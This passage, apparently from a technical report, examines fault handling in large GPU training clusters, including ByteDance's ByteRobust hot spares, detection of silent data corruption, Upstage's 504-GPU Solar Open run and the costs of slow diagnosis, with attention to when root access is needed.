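Evicting machines freely is practical only if replacements are ready. ByteRobust keeps a pool of hot spares, which load their software in advance and then wait in a low-power state until the controller activates them.

To set the size of the pool, ByteDance estimates from past data the probability p that a machine fails on a given day. If machines fail independently, the number of failures among n machines follows a binomial distribution:

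P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines out of n. The pool size is the 99th percentile of this distribution, the smallest number of spares that would be enough on at least 99 percent of days. This gives two spares for 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024.

The paper doesn't give p, but a value of about 0.12 percent reproduces all four pool sizes. At that rate, 1,024 machines have an average of 1.2 failures a day, and four spares are enough on 99.1 percent of days. The pool grows much more slowly than the cluster because random variation is smaller relative to the size of a larger cluster. Four spares add 0.4 percent to the cost of 1,024 machines.

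A less reliable cluster would need more spares. Meta's Llama 3 job had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each interruption had removed one server, the same formula would give nine spares for 1,024 servers, which is still less than 1 percent.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes machines fail independently. In ByteDance's test cluster, a failed switch can disconnect 32 machines at once, and a pool of four spares could not replace them. Over-eviction can also require more spares than the pool holds. In ByteDance's job on 9,600 GPUs, or 1,200 machines, a pipeline group contained eight machines, but with a failure rate of 0.12 percent the formula gives only five spares for a cluster of that size. When the pool runs short, ByteRobust has to prepare the missing machines before the job can restart. An operator that expects to evict whole groups often would do better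 to size the pool for groups.

In simulated evictions on up to 16,384 GPUs, restarting with spare machines was up to 10.9 times faster than resubmitting the whole job, even with switch failures included.

Over-eviction also affects where ByteRobust stores checkpoints. It saves a checkpoint at every training step in each machine's main memory and on its local disks, with a backup on another machine. If the backup were in the same pipeline group, evicting the group would destroy both copies, so ByteRobust puts it on a machine outside all of the original machine's groups. Saving this often reduced training speed by less than 0.9 percent. Because checkpoints are stored locally, an evicted machine may contain recent pieces of the model in memory and on disk, which an operator would have to erase before letting staff examine the machine.

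### Results on 9,600 GPUs

ByteDance used ByteRobust to train a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months, and effective training time reached 97 percent. It also trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input, on the same cluster for a month. Effective training time was somewhat lower for this model because its more specialized code caused more rollbacks and restarts. The table shows how ByteRobust resolved the incidents in each job.

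| Response | First model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Automated eviction and restart | 128 (73.1%) | 71 (56.8%) |
| Over-eviction after comparing stack traces | 15 (8.6%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Code rollback | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |
| Planned change to code or data | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |

The first job had 175 recorded incidents, or one every 12 hours. Llama 3's training on 16,384 GPUs stopped about every three hours, so Meta's result of more than 90 percent was harder to achieve than the comparison with 97 percent suggests. If the 175 incidents account for all of the lost 3 percent, each took up an average of about 22 minutes. As in Meta's runs, this left little time to diagnose faults manually before a restart.

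Wan and colleagues also compared ByteRobust with the common practice of running targeted stress tests after a failure. ByteRobust recovered from a CUDA error in 93 seconds on average, while the stress tests alone took 518. Problems with invalid numbers still took 71 minutes to resolve on average.

Across a broader group of 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs, eviction after the real-time checks resolved 32.52 percent of failures, retries 22.70 percent, code rollbacks 9.20 percent and replay 1.23 percent. The paper doesn't say what resolved the other 34.35 percent.

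ByteRobust's design includes two other automated methods, over-eviction based on stack traces and eviction after tests on a stopped job. In the two jobs in the table, over-eviction accounted for nearly 10 percent of incidents, excluding planned changes. If the 19 jobs were similar, about a quarter of failures would remain, and eviction after tests is the most likely explanation for most of them. But some of them may have needed manual work, so the figures don't prove that automation handled every failure.

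The sample may also be small. The four percentages are consistent with as few as 163 failures, in which case replay would have resolved only two.

### The cost of removing healthy machines

In the 9,600-GPU job, over-eviction typically removed six or seven healthy machines along with one or two faulty ones, in total less than 1 percent of the cluster. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang by hand. On 1,200 machines, such a delay would waste about 1,800 machine-hours, as much as keeping seven healthy machines out of service for more than ten days. The advantage of over-eviction is smaller for small jobs, where one pipeline group may be a large part of the cluster.

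EUD and the network tests sometimes raise false alarms, which lead ByteRobust to evict working machines. EUD also misses about 30 percent of GPUs that silently give wrong results. In one case, running EUD removed a limit that engineers had placed on the GPUs' clock frequency, and the GPUs then slowed down during training. Wan and colleagues attribute these problems to diagnostic tools that lag behind new hardware, and expect over-eviction to become less necessary as the tools improve.

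ByteRobust also works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a healthy GPU in such a job may be idle while it waits for an outside tool, such as a search engine. A system designed for machines that all behave alike can wrongly treat the idle GPU as faulty. ByteRobust restarts the entire job after a failure, which discards unfinished answers.

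RobustRL separately monitors and restarts the machines that generate answers and those that train the model. In a test on 256 GPUs with frequent artificial faults, it kept effective training time above 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for ByteRobust. RobustRL's advantage came from more specialized automation, and no engineer logged in to diagnose the faults.

### Where human work and privileged access remained

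ByteRobust postpones some of the diagnosis until training has resumed. In one case, a job hung while ByteDance was evaluating a model. The comparison of stack traces pointed to a pipeline group of six machines, and ByteRobust replaced all of them. Stress tests on the evicted machines took several days to show that two had defective GPU cores. The paper doesn't say how much of the testing was manual or whether engineers logged in as root, but by then the machines were no longer part of the job.

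Planned changes to the code also require people. ByteRobust applies urgent changes immediately and holds the others until the next failure, or for up to about a day, so that they share a restart. On 1,024 machines, updating the software in place took 65 seconds, while resubmitting the job took 768 seconds. Engineers can write and submit these changes without a root shell on any of the machines.

The automation still needs privileged access. ByteRobust's agent reads Xid errors from the host's system log, and the tests include EUD, which must run as root. To capture stack traces, it uses py-spy, an open-source tool that reads the memory of another running program. Ray's *Profiling with py-spy* explains that this requires a permission called SYS_PTRACE. Kubernetes, which many operators use to run containers, does not grant this permission by default, and its stricter security standards forbid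 it.

Some GPU clouds grant SYS_PTRACE anyway. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, already gives it to the containers that run training jobs so that customers can use stack-tracing tools. The permission is sensitive because a program that can read a training process's memory could copy more than its stack traces. ByteRobust keeps checkpoint data in main memory, so a modified tracer might be able to copy parts of the model.

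As with Meta's tool, a tenant on a rented cluster could run the tracer inside its own containers. The provider's software would still check the hardware and the system log, but it wouldn't need to read the job's memory. SCOUT's method for hangs would need even less access. The training program writes a short record of its progress to a shared area of memory, and a separate process compares these records across machines, so no tool has to inspect the rest of the program's memory.

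## GPUs that give wrong results without an error

Meta's and ByteDance's systems mostly respond to visible signs of failure, such as an error message, a failed check or a stalled collective operation. Silent data corruption may cause none of these, in which case training continues with wrong numbers. These faults are the hardest for automated health checks to detect, and an operator could plausibly argue that only a person logged in to the machine can find them.

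### How a faulty GPU passes its tests

In each clock cycle, electrical signals travel along paths of transistors in a chip and must settle before the next cycle begins. A small defect can slow one path without breaking it. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues explain in *LLM-PRISM* (2026) that such a marginal circuit may fail only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds, and only on data that use the slow path. A factory test that doesn't combine the right data with the right conditions will miss the defect.

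Other GPUs work correctly when new and then wear out. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only 25 percent of the faults, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' resistance. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more over time.

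These faults can affect only some of a GPU's calculations. When ByteDance repeated the work that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one fault to a single execution unit, a small part of the GPU. The unit gave wrong answers with its matrix hardware but correct ones when it did the same calculation with its ordinary arithmetic circuits. Error-correcting code (ECC) does not catch such faults because it protects stored data rather than arithmetic.

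A single wrong bit can greatly change a number. BF16, a common number format in training, stores the size of a number as a power of two, using eight exponent bits. Flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), which is 2 for the lowest bit (j = 0), 256 for j = 3 and about 4.3 billion for j = 5.

The error then spreads through the collective operation that combines gradients. Suppose 1,000 copies of the model average their gradients and one value in one copy is too large by a billion. The average is too large by a million, and every copy applies it to its weights. All the copies then have the same weights, so comparing them doesn't reveal where the error began. Checkpoints saved after that point also contain the error.

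### How often it happens

Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. Google had earlier estimated in *Gemini* (2023), its paper on the first Gemini models, that such events would affect training every week or two. Google trained the largest of these models on its own TPU chips, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to GPUs.

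The 37 numerical interruptions in Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs came from only seven hosts, an average of about five each. Salpekar and colleagues took hours or days to find these hosts. If Meta had removed each host after its first interruption, it would have avoided the other 30.

In one of these cases, the visible damage was limited to 32 consecutive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. During training, those 32 parameters, all in one expert (a subnetwork) of one layer, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers looked up which server held that part of the model and used diagnostic tools to confirm that the host was faulty.

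ByteDance has the best data on errors that didn't stop a job. Lei and colleagues checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused an observable failure, so counts of interruptions, like Meta's, may miss most cases. ByteDance's rate is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs and one every 19 hours on 100,000. These incidents are much rarer than other failures, so a slow investigation is acceptable if training can continue in the meantime.

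### What a faulty GPU does to a model

Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the effect of lasting hardware defects on training in three stages:

1. They simulated defects in the detailed circuit design of the H100, choosing locations in proportion to each unit's area on the chip. This gave more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output.
2. They kept only the patterns that the GPU's own protections had failed to catch.
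3. They reproduced these errors in software while training small language models on 16 GPUs. One GPU was "faulty" in each run, and at each training step it made an error with a fixed probability.

The researchers completed 7,664 training runs with the 124-million-parameter and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an older language model. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives the results for the smaller model in three number formats. "Unchanged" means that perplexity was within 1 percent of a run without faults. The "unchanged" figures are calculated here as the remainder after the other outcomes.

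| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 training runs crashed most often but almost never produced a finished model with worse perplexity. Operators may be better off with a crash than with a worse model, because a crash triggers an investigation.

Runs went wrong in four ways. In some, the loss (the model's prediction error) jumped and then recovered. In others, the jumps became too frequent for training to recover. A third group ended with a worse loss without warning. In the last group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted steadily away from those of a healthy run. Models whose loss had recovered or looked normal still scored lower on two language tests.

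Perplexity didn't change measurably when errors occurred in up to 1 percent of steps, but it did when they occurred in 5 percent or more. Errors in the gradients of the weights themselves did little harm, partly because averaging across GPUs diluted them, even though it also spread them to every GPU. The more damaging errors occurred earlier in the calculation, before any averaging.

The usual safeguard is to skip a training step if the loss is not a valid number (NaN). This prevented many crashes, but some FP16 runs still finished with perplexity far above normal. The percentages in the table depend on the error rates the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a real faulty GPU would spoil a model. The models tested were also thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones.

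In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found another reason not to rely on the loss. They flipped bits in different parts of two small models. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words a model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts caused a bigger initial jump in the loss, which later faded.

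### Why standard tests are not enough

NVIDIA's *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)* lists checks of a GPU's arithmetic units, data transfers and memory. These are the right parts to test, but EUD caught only 70 percent of silently faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Wan and colleagues describe one incident in which the error appeared only with a particular data type, and not on every attempt. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of offline stress tests to find the faulty machines.

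In later tests by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's diagnostics took hours to run and caught only two of eight faulty machines, a lower rate than the earlier 70 percent. All eight had entered the cluster after passing ByteDance's screening, which had filtered out the easily detected faults. The 70 percent figure is probably closer to what EUD achieves on an unscreened fleet.

Later tests can miss a fault that an earlier test found. A diagnostic tool found a memory fault in one GPU, but after a reboot the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted training again, and the tool reported the same fault. An operator that reboots a machine to erase a tenant's data should therefore run the tests first, or keep the record of the earlier fault.

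### Comparing machines that should agree

Two healthy GPUs should produce the same bits if they do exactly the same calculation, including adding numbers in the same order. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, because GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they become available. The order affects the result because computers round numbers. For example, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 equals 1, but (1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because the 1 is lost in rounding.

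Deterministic training runs calculations in a fixed order. Meta built a version that runs on a single host, uses the same data each time, turns off certain optimizations and forces NVIDIA's software library to use repeatable algorithms. After a set number of steps, it compares checkpoints from different hosts, and any host whose checkpoint differs is suspect. A model with 2 trillion parameters wouldn't fit on one host, so the test presumably uses a smaller one.

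ByteDance has a similar test for jobs that produce invalid numbers. If EUD and the network tests find nothing, each machine loads a small reference model with the same type of structure as the real one and runs one training step, using weights and input fixed in advance. The system evicts any machine whose output is wrong by even one bit. A cloud provider could run this test without seeing a tenant's weights.

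A reference model may not trigger the fault. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be defective, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, an operator would need about 114 runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

### Finding one machine with two replays

As a last resort, ByteRobust replays the job on small groups of machines, a method Wan and colleagues call dual-phase replay. It uses a shortened model and fewer copies of it, but divides each copy among GPUs in the same way, so the pattern of calculation and communication stays realistic.

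The paper's example has 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, split into n = 6 groups of m = 4. The first replay groups consecutive machines, so machine x belongs to group ⌊x/4⌋ (x divided by 4, rounded down). The second replay groups machines by the remainder when x is divided by 6.

| Group | Machines in first replay | Machines in second replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 6, 12, 18 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 7, **13**, 19 |
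| 2 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2, 8, 14, 20 |
| 3 | 12, **13**, 14, 15 | 3, 9, 15, 21 |
| 4 | 16, 17, 18, 19 | 4, 10, 16, 22 |
| 5 | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 5, 11, 17, 23 |

If group 3 fails in the first replay and group 1 in the second, the suspect is machine 13, the only machine in both groups, since ⌊13/4⌋ = 3 and 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. Only one suspect remains whenever m is no larger than n, because m consecutive numbers then all have different remainders when divided by n. If m is larger than n, up to m/n machines (rounded up) remain suspects.

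The method assumes that one machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical of these incidents. It also works only if the fault appears in both replays. If the fault has a 50% chance of appearing in each replay, the method succeeds only a quarter of the time. Training is paused while the replays occupy the cluster, although ByteDance rarely had to use them.

### Replaying the exact job

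Zheng and colleagues concluded that a smaller model sacrifices too much realism. Their system, SDCHunter, repeats the steps that raised the alarm with the same model, checkpoint, data and order of communication:

1. It divides the copies of the model into two halves and gives both halves the same data.
2. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the two halves disagree, a third replay on healthy spare machines shows which is wrong.
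3. It removes the group of machines with the wrong fingerprint and restarts training from the last good checkpoint.
4. It then replays the faulty step on the removed group and on a healthy one. The first number that differs identifies the defective GPU.

With SDCHunter, training resumes within an hour. Finding the faulty GPU takes less than another hour and doesn't delay the job further, whereas diagnosis previously took days. SDCHunter requires training to be deterministic at all times, which changed the length of a training step by less than 0.01 percent.

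ByteDance has found 40 defective GPUs with SDCHunter. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100 percent of confirmed faulty GPUs, while standard hardware tools detected 30 percent. The comparison probably favors SDCHunter, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of the same 40 GPUs that SDCHunter had found. It also detected 91 percent of the artificial faults that the researchers injected.

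SDCHunter starts only after something looks wrong. To find errors that nobody has noticed, Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, which checks calculations during training. One check uses the fact that if C = AB and **1** is a column of ones, then C**1** = A(B**1**). Both sides give the row sums of C, and calculating the right side takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. Training already repeats some calculations to save memory, and AEGIS also compares the two results. It confirms suspicious cases when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

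AEGIS found the 18 incidents described above and slowed training by 0.86 percent. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover. Further cases may have gone undetected.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a way to undo the damage automatically, by detecting suspicious changes to the weights and recomputing the latest step. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At ByteDance, the operator would still have to remove the machine, because every incident that AEGIS detected came from a lasting defect that could recur on the same GPU.

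### What the investigators needed

None of these investigations clearly depended on a root shell on a live host. Salpekar and colleagues don't describe the diagnostic tools used in the 32-parameter case or say whether engineers ran them as root. The decisive clue was the map of which server held which part of the model.

Logging in to the host might have revealed little, because Zheng and colleagues found no difference between healthy and defective GPUs in their hardware error reports, performance counters, clock speeds or temperatures. Adding detailed measurement to the calculations could even hide the fault. It lowered the error rates on two defective GPUs, probably because the extra work changed the timing.

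The table shows what each method requires on a rented cluster where the provider controls the host.

| Method | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| EUD | Root on a machine that has left the job | Provider, through a program |
| Single-host deterministic training or reference model | A test model and an idle machine | Provider or tenant |
| Dual-phase replay | Training code and groups of machines | Tenant |
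| SDCHunter | Exact model, checkpoint, data and code | Tenant |
| AEGIS | Changes to the training code | Tenant |

The tenant owns the training code and the mapping from model to machine. A provider's engineer with root access could copy both from the host, but would still need to understand the tenant's software to use them.

On a rented cluster, the harder problem is getting the tenant and the provider to agree that a machine is faulty. A tenant may find that a GPU corrupts its training, while the provider erases the server, runs EUD and finds nothing. The provider might then rent the machine to someone else. Given EUD's record, a pass is weak evidence against a tenant's replay that shows a fault, but giving the provider that replay could expose the tenant's model.

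The tenant may be able to send a smaller test instead. Zheng and colleagues reproduced errors on three defective GPUs with repeated matrix multiplications, varying only the data type and the range of the input numbers. A provider could run such a test without the tenant's weights. Reproducing rarer faults may still require the original data, and the tenant would then have to run the replay itself before giving up the machine.

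## A 504-GPU cluster run by five organizations

Meta and ByteDance control their own clusters and have large teams that build fault-handling software. Smaller developers often depend on several companies, each running one part of the system. Upstage, a South Korean AI company, worked this way when it trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, between August and December 2025. The cluster had 63 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The training job used 60 servers, which left three as spares.

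Lablup, whose Backend.AI software scheduled the jobs, describes the run in *From Detection to Recovery*. The paper draws on 73 days of operating logs and 55 days of metrics.

### Who ran each part

| Organization | Responsibility | Contribution when loading data became slow |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom (SKT) | Cloud operations | Infrastructure and operational support |
| Upstage | Model development | Details of the workload and a new loading method |
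| Lablup | Scheduling and recovery software | Scheduler data |
| NVIDIA Korea | Hardware | Driver-level diagnostics |
| VAST Data | Storage | Analysis and tuning of the storage system |

The five organizations shared one monitoring system. Programs on every server collected readings from the GPUs, operating system, network and scheduler every 30 seconds. Staff could compare these readings on a single timeline.

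Lablup doesn't say who could log in to the servers or who had root. Backend.AI runs an agent program on each server that creates containers and assigns GPUs to them. This normally requires root or equivalent privileges, so at least one program probably had them.

The storage system was as sensitive as the GPU servers. The job saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, each containing about 1.3 TB of model weights and other training state. Unless Upstage had encrypted the checkpoints, any storage administrator could have copied the complete model without logging in to a GPU server.

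### A slowdown that appeared only at 60 servers

The job had to load its training data from VAST's storage before it could start. Tests on two to four servers revealed no major problem, but with 60 servers, loading took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Each slow start wasted about 3,840 GPU-hours.

No single team's data explained the delay. The application's logs showed only that training started late. The storage metrics did not show which pattern of requests was responsible, and each server was receiving data at an unremarkable 4 to 10 GiB per second.

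The teams found the cause by putting their data on the same timeline. Upstage's software was supposed to read large, continuous blocks, but the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests. Sixty servers sending these requests at once overloaded the service that keeps track of files.

According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), every worker process had been loading the whole dataset before selecting its own share. Upstage changed the software so that each worker opened only the files it needed, which cut loading to about eight minutes. Lablup also credits changes to the storage system, including deleting files in the background and adjusting how much data to read ahead. Neither company measured the two effects separately.

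Shared data was enough to locate the problem, and the main fix was in Upstage's own code. However, some of the work may have involved root access to the servers. Read-ahead is often set on the machine that reads the data, which requires root, and NVIDIA's driver diagnostics may have required it too. Lablup argues that no team could have found the cause alone, though it sells the platform that combined the data. Spare servers would not have helped, because no server was broken.

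### Looking for warnings before a GPU fails

If a server's metrics changed before one of its GPUs failed, software could save a checkpoint and replace the server in time. Lablup looked for such changes before the 10 failures that Xid messages had pinpointed. All 60 servers were doing the same work, so it compared each failing server with the other 59. It used about 305 of the 751 metrics that the monitoring system collected.

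No metric stood out in every type of failure. When the server gpu071 had an NVLink failure, the number of interrupts (signals from devices to the main processor) fell from about 300,000 to below 100,000 per 30 seconds. When gpu096 had an uncorrectable memory error, its requests to the file system slowed sharply. The metrics with the strongest signal differed even between two NVLink failures on gpu071.

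In many cases the metrics changed only when the Xid message appeared, so they could help identify a failed server but gave no warning. Searching 305 metrics also produces false leads. If each had a 1 percent chance of looking unusual on a healthy server, about three would do so per comparison, on average. Lablup examined the failures after they happened and has not yet established how many false alarms a live system would raise.

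The most promising warning came from a GPU that never produced an Xid message. It had been replacing rows of memory with spare ones after correctable errors, which NVIDIA advises operators to ignore. Starting around October 28, the number of replaced rows rose past 200 within a week and eventually reached 254. On November 17, staff replaced the GPU because the server no longer detected it. An alert on the sudden rise would have given more than a week's notice, but this was only one GPU. DCGM already reports the count, so an operator can watch for such a rise without anyone logging in to the server.

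Better prediction would have saved little training time. The job stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or once every 56 hours, and lost 22.6 hours of work since the preceding checkpoints. This is about 1.7 percent of the total. Saving checkpoints more often would have recovered part of it. If saving takes time δ and the job's MTBF is M, the standard estimate of the best interval between checkpoints is:

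T = √(2 × δ × M)

With δ = 18 seconds and M = 56.2 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is 45 minutes. For most of the run, the job saved every 134 minutes. Checkpoints and lost work together take up a fraction δ/T + T/(2M) of the running time, where T is the interval. That is 2.2 percent at 134 minutes and 1.3 percent at 45 minutes.

### Servers that operators kept out of the job

Each 60-server session left out three of the 63 servers. Across 224 multi-server sessions in 73 days, gpu074, gpu119 and gpu086 accounted for more than half of all exclusions. If the scheduler had excluded servers at random, any three would have accounted for about 5 percent of them.

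Operators caused much of this pattern. When they suspected a server, they started a small job on it so that the scheduler could not assign it to the main job. The table shows how much of each server's excluded time overlapped with such a small job, and the server's share of the 10 Xid failures. A dash means Lablup gives no figure.

| Server | Excluded time that overlapped with a small job | Xid failures |
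|---|---|---|
| gpu074 | 100% | 0 |
| gpu119 | 69% | 0 |
| gpu086 | 97% | 0 |
| gpu116 | 99.6% | 1 |
| gpu113 | 92% | 0 |
| gpu122 | 72% | 1 |
| gpu085 | 4% | 2 |
| gpu071 | – | 3 |

The three servers excluded most had none of the Xid failures. Operators had excluded gpu074 and gpu119 because they slowed training, and a slow server may not report an error. Their lack of Xid failures is weak evidence that the three servers were healthy, because a server that rarely joins the job has few chances to fail during it.

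The evidence for retiring gpu071 is stronger. It failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29. If 10 failures were spread at random over 60 servers, there would be about a 3 percent chance that at least one server had three or more. A rule that removed a server after its second failure in a month would have prevented the third interruption. Meta's research clusters already use software that identifies bad servers from their history.

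Slow servers need a different rule. An operator should test one under a standard workload before returning it to the manufacturer, because slowness doesn't prove that the hardware is bad. Lin and colleagues (2025), whose work Lablup cites, attributed most slowdowns in production training clusters to unevenly divided work and software pauses. On this cluster, the training software didn't record the speed of each step in a way that operators could use, so they found slow servers only by comparing whole sessions. Recording step speed in a usable form would let software flag slow servers sooner.

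Keeping suspect servers in the cluster also used up the spares. Pattabiraman and colleagues distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. A spare can cover for a server that fails at random until staff repair it, but a server with a lasting, systematic fault reduces the number of spares by one until someone removes it. With three suspect servers in a 63-server cluster, a job that needs 60 has no spares left.

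### What automatic restarts achieved

Backend.AI can restart a failed job automatically, and operators set it to wait ten minutes before each attempt. Lablup identified 12 series of automatic restarts, totaling 73 attempts. Four series (33 percent) got training running again, three of them on the first retry. One of the four recovered from an Xid 94 memory error. By comparison, 13 of the 104 sessions that people started by hand (12.5 percent) reached training.

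Lablup says the automatic success rate is 2.7 times higher, but it compares whole series of automatic retries with single manual attempts. If each successful series ended with its first success, only four of 61 automatic retries worked, or about 7 percent, which is lower than the manual rate.

The median downtime was 1.9 hours for the four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones. The automatic recoveries probably involved easier problems, so these figures don't show how much time automation saved. Automation helped more clearly at night and on weekends, when nobody might be available to restart the job. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours.

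The other eight series failed, mostly because of software or network errors that a restart could not fix. In one, the job failed 30 times in a row. Lablup says the failed series wasted 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7 percent of total training time. It probably meant 35 hours of the whole job, or about 16,800 GPU-hours, because that would match the percentage.

Two long delays occurred because nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses after a hardware replacement. Servers could not rejoin the cluster, so the job could not get the 60 servers it needed. The operators solved this by switching to licenses that any server could use.

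Lablup proposes that software choose its response according to the Xid code. It would retry at once for some codes, reset the GPU before retrying for others, and stop and notify staff if a GPU had fallen off the bus. Staff would not need a root shell for the retries or resets.

### Do small teams need to log in?

*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes another job on 60 servers, this one using 480 older A100 GPUs. NVIDIA hosted and maintained the cluster. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and the team kept four spare servers outside the job. After a failure, the team immediately swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The failures also included storage errors and outages of NVIDIA's cloud service, many of which the team could not have fixed even with root access to a GPU server.

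The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models on up to 2,048 H100 GPUs in its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5. The machine was new and had not yet entered regular service, which made faulty GPUs more likely. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) attributes the most common interruptions to hardware. After each interruption, someone had to resubmit the job by hand, and once other users had access, the job also had to wait for free servers.

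Resubmitting a job requires only an ordinary user account. The user can also submit a second job in advance and have Slurm, the scheduler on MareNostrum 5, start it automatically when the first one ends. The Barcelona team recommends this feature to reduce manual work.

None of these accounts states whether staff used root to diagnose faults. Teams that automated their recovery over time provide better evidence. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a tool that K2's developers built for its successor, which detects hardware faults and restarts the job. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the same developers treated automatic restarts as routine and counted only deliberate changes to the configuration, data or code as interventions. In one case, the software resumed training from the same checkpoint more than 40 times because the loss kept jumping, and training got past this point only after a return to an earlier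 checkpoint. Engineers make such decisions from the training record, which they can read without root on a server.

*SIGMA* (2025) reports a similar change on a cluster where single jobs used up to 2,048 AI chips. Between March and July, the share of hardware failures that software resolved without human help rose from 43 to 98 percent, and the longest time a job ran before failing rose from 24 to 80 hours. Some of this improvement may have come from staff removing early defects in the new hardware.

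Simple tools can also help very small teams. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a 16-GPU job that hung for about three hours because the data were divided slightly unevenly. The hang and the loss of about five hours of unsaved progress wasted roughly 130 GPU-hours. The team then added six checks before each launch, including one for this imbalance. Together, the checks take less than three seconds.

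Restarting the training processes on the same hardware can resolve many failures without a spare or a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which such restarts could resolve 73 percent of failures. The figure from ByteDance's large jobs was only 23 percent, so a small team can't assume that restarts will be enough.

Most of the manual work in these runs therefore seems to result from missing tools or spares, although unexplained network errors and slow servers may still require an engineer. Small teams also have less reason to automate. Solar Open's job stopped about every 56 hours, so an extra hour of manual diagnosis each time would waste less than 2 percent of its time, compared with a third for a job that fails every three hours. A small team loses little time by having an engineer log in and investigate, even when replacing the server first would work just as well.

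## What slow diagnosis costs a 4,096-GPU job

Slow diagnosis costs more for a job larger than Solar Open's, because the larger job fails more often and each hour of waiting leaves more GPUs idle. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, published a model of these costs. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) uses it to compare cloud providers. The model can also show whether in-place debugging saves money, because it separates the time when the whole job is idle from the time when only the broken machine is.

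### The cost formulas

Unlike a hot spare, a cold spare isn't ready for use, so the job waits until the provider repairs or replaces the failed machine, which typically takes hours or days. Fault-tolerant software, like Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs, lets a job continue without returning to a checkpoint.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | Time to detect the failure |
| C | Time between checkpoints |
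| S | Time to restart the job |
| F | Time for fault-tolerant software to switch to a spare |
| R | Time to repair or replace the failed machine |
| J | Number of GPUs in the job |
| B | "Blast radius", the number of GPUs that one failure takes out of service |

The loss per failure, in GPU-hours, is:

Cold spares: (D + C/2 + S + R) × J

Hot spares: (D + C/2 + S) × J + R × B

Fault-tolerant software: (D + F) × J + R × B

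The term C/2 is the work the job has to repeat, since a failure occurs on average halfway between two checkpoints. The cost in dollars is the loss from each failure times the number of failures times the price of a GPU-hour.

The formulas differ most in how they count the repair time R, because the whole job is idle during R with cold spares, while only the unit the operator removed is idle with hot spares.

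### A failure every 6.1 hours

The following example is an original calculation, not one of SemiAnalysis's scenarios. Suppose that a job uses 4,096 GPUs and that each GPU has an MTBF of 25,000 hours, the firm's figure for the better providers. A failure then stops the job every 6.1 hours. If detection takes 15 minutes, the job saves a checkpoint every hour and a restart takes 10 minutes, each failure costs:

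(15 + 30 + 10) minutes × 4,096 GPUs ≈ 3,755 GPU-hours

Now suppose that finding the cause takes another 24 hours.

| Arrangement | Cost of the 24-hour diagnosis | Total cost of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spares, 8-GPU server removed | 192 GPU-hours | 3,947 GPU-hours |
| Hot spares, 64-GPU unit removed | 1,536 GPU-hours | 5,291 GPU-hours |
| Cold spares, whole job waits | 98,304 GPU-hours | 102,059 GPU-hours |

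The job would make useful progress about 86 percent of the time with hot spares, compared with 18 percent with cold spares and a 24-hour wait after each failure.

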